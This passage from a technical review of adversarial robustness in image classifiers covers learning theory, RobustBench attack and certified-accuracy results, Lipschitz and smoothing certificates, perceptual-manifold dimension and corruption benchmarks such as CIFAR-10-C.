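This result is compatible with that of Melamed and colleagues because the two concern different classifiers. The most accurate classifier in this example ignores every direction outside the data subspace, while a network with leftover starting weights still responds to some of them. Javanmard and Mehrabi also show that low dimension does not protect every classifier. One that uses only the sign of a single pixel keeps a gap between its robust risk and its error rate, however large n becomes.

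Adversarial training can remove the useless weights even when W is unknown. For a linear classifier with weights θ, an adversary limited to Euclidean length ε lowers the correct score by exactly ε‖θ‖. Any part of θ outside the data subspace increases this loss without helping classify the training data, so the optimal θ has no such part. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the gap then vanishes if ε/s approaches zero and no further function is applied after W. They found the same trend for three such functions in simulations with 100 pixel values and 300 training inputs. Neither the proof nor the simulations cover deep networks.

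A test on images used mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussian distributions fitted to MNIST. One can calculate the most accurate classifier for these mixtures exactly. The gap was smaller when the fitted distributions had fewer dimensions.

### Computational hardness

For some data, a robust classifier exists but could be too hard for any efficient algorithm to find. In an example from cryptography, black and white pixels encode a random message followed by one more bit. That bit gives the class, but it may be reversed, depending on the message and a secret key. One additional gray pixel is 0.02 brighter in class 1 than in class 2.

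An ordinary training algorithm quickly learns to use the gray pixel and makes no errors, but an adversary can erase that pixel's difference between the classes with a change of length 0.01. A robust classifier has to round the other pixels to black or white, decode them and decrypt the result with the key. Pushing one of these pixels past the midpoint takes a change of at least 0.5, so a code that corrects 100 wrong pixels protects against every change shorter than 5. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the class without the gray pixel, though one with unlimited time could try every key.

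Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn proved a related result without cryptography in 2019, in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They constructed a task that has a robust classifier and that a simple linear classifier solves on unaltered data. With unlimited computing time, a moderate number of examples is enough to identify the robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many such averages to find it. Most standard learning methods, including versions of gradient descent, can work from such averages.

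Learning can be hard even when the data are low-dimensional. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* proves that ordinary learning, with no robustness requirement, can be intractable on manifolds of bounded curvature, although it becomes feasible if the manifold's volume is also limited.

Nobody has shown that natural images pose a problem of this kind. Hardness also does not explain the failures on clusters and subspaces described above. Standard clustering methods can find the centers of tight, well-separated clusters, and for data on a subspace, principal component analysis finds a subspace that contains the data. A robust classifier is easy to compute in both cases, but ordinary gradient training does not find one.

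## From guarantees to measured performance under attack and corruption

The theorems about training concern simplified data and mostly shallow networks. Researchers therefore have to measure the robustness of large networks on photographs, using certificates, attacks or corruptions. They rarely apply all three to the same network, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Certificates and attacks on matching perturbation sets

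RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Because developers could tune a defense to those four, the organizers also accept results from attacks adapted to a specific defense. They rank networks by their lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far.

On CIFAR-10, the usual adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The leading network correctly labels 73.71% of images under this attack and 93.68% of unaltered images. Its developers trained it in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

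The table sets high attack accuracies beside high certified accuracies for the same perturbation sets.

| Perturbation set | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 70.7% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 40.1% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, Euclidean length up to 1 | 67.0% | – |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4/255 | – | 62.1% |

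The certified figures for Euclidean length come from the diffusion methods of Chen and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues. Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached 40.06% in 2022 with networks whose neurons compute distances, so no layer can amplify the largest change to its inputs. Zekai Wang and colleagues reported the 84.86% accuracy under attack in 2023.

For ImageNet, the two kinds of test hardly overlap. RobustBench has no Euclidean track for it, and the usual attack can change each of 150,528 pixel values by 4/255, which gives a Euclidean length of up to 6.1. The best certified accuracy at radius 3 is the 29% that Hedayatnia and colleagues measured on 100 images, so Euclidean certificates do not cover all the changes this attack can make.

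These certificates need thousands of noisy copies per image. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant need only one pass, and they have improved quickly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image and absolute values. None of these operations can increase a distance, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On CIFAR-10, its largest network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing still does better. Its certified accuracy is 70.7% at radius 0.5, so it must be at least that high at 0.28.

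The difference is much greater on ImageNet. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network and 67.0% for smoothing.

Making LipNeXt larger improved its certified accuracy only when it had enough training data. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, a network four times as large was more accurate on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding training images from a diffusion model solved this problem. The leading network on RobustBench also learned from synthetic images, so a generative model of natural images can improve both guaranteed and measured robustness without being part of the final classifier.

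### What the gap means

The two figures in each row of the table belong to different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same value. The leading CIFAR-10 network has a true robust accuracy of at most 73.71%, with no proven minimum. This upper bound applies only to that network.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be tiny when both are measured on the same network. RobustBench includes a five-layer network from 2020 with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an attack accuracy of 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The proof is therefore almost perfectly tight, and the network trails the leader by 41 points because it is a weaker classifier, with 44.73% accuracy on unaltered images.

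Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a linear classifier has an exact certificate even if its margins are tiny. They also explain when a Lipschitz certificate is exact. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their scores, F, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius is |F(x)|. This radius equals the distance to the decision boundary if the gradient of F has length 1 all the way there, but is only half that distance if the gradient has length one half.

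Architecture also contributes to the gap. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, but the network with the highest accuracy under attack on ImageNet is a transformer. Smoothing avoids this problem because it works with any base classifier.

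Part of the gap may also come from weak attacks. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations of a network's features around their mean, raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that computed gradients through a smooth approximation of MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, eliminating the apparent gain. On another MeanSparse network, accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. The 62.1% for ImageNet in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is also a MeanSparse network's AutoAttack accuracy. The ImageNet record before MeanSparse was 59.56%.

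Bunzel compares 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones to measure how much less accurate robust networks are. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, networks trained against changes of 8/255 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the differences were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The comparison between similar architectures is better evidence of how robust training affects accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have stronger architectures.

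### A cheaper guarantee for most inputs

Researchers can also reduce the computation a certificate requires by weakening its guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace smoothing's certification step with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold on calibration images so that, for any adversary limited to radius r, the test approves a changed label for at most a fraction α of future inputs on average.

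The simplest version counts false approvals on noisy calibration images and requires their share, with a small correction for sample size, to be at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%. By the smoothing theorem, an adversary who moves an image by 0.14 can raise a risk of 2.7% to no more than 5%.

On ImageNet, this kind of test approved 56% of images with one pass, while the full certificate approved 70% with 1,950 passes. Both also needed 50 more passes to find the majority label. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, this guarantee also covers inputs that an adversary has already altered, because only the original images have to resemble the calibration images. But it limits only the average failure rate, so failures could concentrate in one class.

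### Structural defenses without certificates

Several defenses on the RobustBench list use the structure of natural data but offer no proof of robustness. A 2020 network trained with a penalty based on the data manifold was 90.84% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 1.35% accurate under AutoAttack. Another, trained to arrange the images of each class in clusters, fell from 91.03% to 0.00%.

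The k-winners-take-all network, which uses sparse activations, did little better. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and a longer search with two of the same attacks reduced it to 7.40%.

These failures do not contradict the theorems on manifolds, clusters and sparsity. The certificates discussed earlier require a measured margin and a bound on how quickly the classifier's output can change, and a training penalty that only encourages a certain structure provides neither.

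Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, do prove theorems about a training method of this kind. Their datasets have many images of some classes and few of others. During training, the attack searches for the change δ that maximizes

loss(x + δ) − λ·d(x + δ),

where d is the squared distance from the altered image's features to a learned manifold for its class. They report higher AutoAttack accuracy than earlier methods, especially for rare classes.

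One theorem states that the true robust risk exceeds the training objective by at most a term proportional to 1/λ, but this cannot hold in general. Suppose an unaltered image lies on the manifold and has a loss of 0.1, and one change raises the loss to 5 but moves the image off the manifold, with d = 0.5. With λ = 100, the change scores 5 − 100 × 0.5 = −45, below the unaltered image's 0.1, so the training attack does not select it, although a real adversary could. Raising λ makes this problem worse. The proof assumes that natural images rarely lie far from the manifold, but this does not restrict the adversary. AutoAttack does not apply the penalty, so the measured gains are better evidence for the method than this theorem is.

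### The region a network assigns to a class

Even the best networks on RobustBench fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason. Photographs of cats occupy few dimensions of image space, but a network's "perceptual manifold" for cats, the set of images it confidently labels "cat", extends in nearly every dimension, so every image lies close to it.

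They define it as all images for which the network assigns the class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly move in the direction that raises the class's probability fastest, clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability exceeds 0.9, and collect up to a million images this way.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_n are the variances of the samples along their principal components, it is

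(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

When the variances are equal in all n directions, the result is n. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. A separate neighbor-based estimate gives only a lower bound for large regions.

The table gives typical values for one CIFAR-10 class, out of 3,072 dimensions.

| Images | Participation ratio | Neighbor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 20 |
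| Region of an ordinary network | 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Region of the most robust networks | 250 | 150 |

The same pattern appears in larger images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. For CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, it was over 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters. However, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and caption, while real photographs typically score about 0.3 with simple captions. The sampled region therefore leaves out most photographs that fit the caption.

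Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower dimension by both measures. The search also had to move farther from the starting noise to reach lower-dimensional regions, with squared distances rising from near zero for the highest dimensions to about 600 for the lowest. For comparison, two random noise images differ by a squared distance of 512 on average. Searches that started from photographs gave slightly smaller distances but ranked the networks similarly. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same correlations.

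Most samples look like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks are recognizable. For a network with 71% attack accuracy, the recognizable samples are the horse, dog and deer, whose regions have participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43% attack accuracy, the ratios range from about 1,400 to 3,000, and no samples are recognizable.

A simple model of the proposed mechanism treats the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in n dimensions. On average, the directions outside the ellipsoid's own contribute (n − d)/6 to its squared distance from a random image. For n = 3,072, this is about 510 when d = 10 and 2 when d = 3,060. In the simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to the full 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the maximum length of the usual CIFAR-10 attack,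 so the model does not account for attacks that small.

### Why the correlation does not show a cause

The participation ratio can be much smaller than the number of dimensions in the usual sense. If overall brightness accounts for 30% of the variance in a set of photographs, their participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3², or about 11, even if hundreds of other directions carry important detail. In the usual sense, the set of images with a probability above 0.9 has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network with continuous outputs, because any small enough change to an image in the set leaves it there.

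The figure of 3,060 also depends on where the search begins. A million images of pure uniform noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because random sampling makes some directions appear more variable than others. For an ordinary network, a tiny change to a noise image is enough to reach the region, so the samples are still almost entirely noise. The result confirms that nearly every noise image lies close to the region, but it gives little information about the region's overall shape.

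Small changes affect a robust network's output less, so the search has to go farther and loses more of the initial noise, which can lower the participation ratio. Robustness may therefore cause the lower measured dimension rather than the reverse.

Differences in confidence also complicate the comparison. Ordinary networks often give correctly labeled photographs a probability above 95%, while robust ones typically give 60% to 70%, so the threshold of 0.9 selects more extreme images for robust networks. Dividing all of a network's scores by 2 leaves every label and every adversarial example unchanged, but it makes the probabilities less extreme, so fewer images exceed 0.9. The search then has to move farther, which would probably reduce the measured dimension without changing true robust accuracy.

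Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires reducing the dimension of these regions to that of human concepts. None of their 18 networks was trained to do this. Most had adversarial training, often with more data or larger architectures, and these factors could affect both dimension and robustness. A proper test would compare otherwise similar networks trained with and without a penalty on dimension, at comparable confidence, under attacks adapted to the penalty.

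### How long corruptions are

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C in 2019 to measure accuracy under corruption. These benchmarks apply each of 15 corruptions to the usual test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as lower contrast and JPEG compression.

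Most of these changes are far larger than any certified radius. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on a 32 by 32 color image has a length of about 0.1·√3,072, or 5.5, while certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already below 50% at radius 1. The same noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 39. To certify a radius of 5.5, randomized smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.45, which is more than the full range of pixel values, even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label.

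A classifier can still do well under such noise because very little of it points toward the decision boundary. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 also produces a change of length 5.5, but all of it lies in one direction. If the boundary is flat and 0.5 away, this change reaches it when the cosine of the angle between the brightness direction and the shortest path to the boundary is at least 0.09. Like brightening, fog and contrast changes alter large areas of the image together.

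Bounding a classifier's average error under random noise also doesn't require a worst-case proof, because random samples are enough. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 randomly drawn noisy copies of an image correctly, its error rate on that image under that noise is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

### Gains on noise and losses on fog

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image and high frequencies describe fine detail. In natural photographs, the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², while Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, so as noise increases, it hides fine detail first.

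In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues used this difference to explain uneven results on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved accuracy on corruptions concentrated in high frequencies, but lowered it on those concentrated in low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast.

For example, suppose each image has a coarse feature a and a fine feature b, both equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. One classifier uses the sign of a + b, and the other uses only the sign of a. If noise with standard deviation 2 affects b, the first classifier makes errors 16% of the time and the second makes none, so training on noisy images favors the second. If fog instead lowers a by 1.2, the second classifier labels every cat a dog, while the first still labels cats correctly because a + b is 0.8.

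Salvatore and colleagues' samples fit this account. Samples from ordinary networks had about equal power at all frequencies, like the noise they started from. Samples from more robust networks had relatively more power at low frequencies, but they still did not match photographs.

Certified classifiers have the same weakness. Jiachen Sun and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on corrupted images and found that its certified accuracy dropped, especially under low-frequency corruptions such as weather effects. The certificates remained valid, but a corruption such as fog may already have made the certified label wrong. The team improved certified accuracy on corrupted images with FourierMix, which trains on changes spread over many frequencies and encourages consistent predictions under noise. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend training data with a wide range of frequencies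 to defend against attacks.

### Sparse convolutional layers

In 2022, Xili Dai and colleagues reported improved robustness to both noise and attack, but provided no certificate. They replaced ordinary convolutional layers with sparse-coding layers, whose dictionary elements are small learned patterns placed at different positions. Each layer runs several steps of a sparse-coding algorithm with a penalty λ on the size of the weights. The networks were about as accurate as conventional ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

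The penalty λ can be changed after training. If an input is noisy, a larger λ makes the layer discard weak patterns, which are more likely to come from the noise, but also removes some real detail. Dai and colleagues found that a suitable λ made the network considerably more robust to corruptions and attacks.

The sparse-coding theorem of Sulam and colleagues would extend to this network only with a positive encoder gap at the actual input and a bound on how much the later layers amplify the remaining change. RobustBench does not list the network for CIFAR-10, so its attack results are not directly comparable with those of the leading defenses. A fair attack requires knowing the λ in use and computing gradients through every step of the sparse-coding algorithm.

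### The same networks under attack and corruption

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the six networks that appear on both RobustBench's attack list and its CIFAR-10-C list. In each attack, the adversary could change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 73.5 |
| Adversarial, 2021, extra images | 92.2 | 66.6 | 82.8 |
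| Adversarial, 2020, extra images | 91.1 | 65.9 | 81.8 |
| Adversarial, 2022, stronger augmentation | 88.7 | 57.8 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial, 2022, larger changes | 85.3 | 58.0 | 76.8 |
| Adversarial, 2020, no extra images | 85.3 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

Corruption lowered accuracy by 21 points for the ordinary network and by about 9 for each adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore helped on average, although it can still reduce accuracy on individual corruptions such as fog or contrast without this showing in an average over 15. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under corruption followed accuracy on unaltered images more closely than it followed accuracy under attack. For example, the two networks from 2022 were almost equally accurate under attack, but differed by 3.3 points on corrupted images and by 3.4 on unaltered ones.

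The best results on corruptions came from other methods. Two entries reached 92.8%, one by combining several kinds of data augmentation with noise and the other by using an ensemble of networks with most of their weights removed. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, reached 89.1%. But adversarial training can improve such methods. With one architecture, AugMix without its consistency penalty reached 86.6%, and adding adversarial training based on the LPIPS similarity measure raised this to 88.5%.

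The size of the changes used in adversarial training matters too. The 2021 network in the table was trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Another network from the same developers, with the same architecture, was trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. It reached 95.7% on unaltered images and 88.2% on corrupted ones, 5.4 points more than the 2021 network in the table reached on corrupted images. The corruption list includes no certified network, so it cannot show whether a larger certified radius goes with better accuracy in fog or noise.
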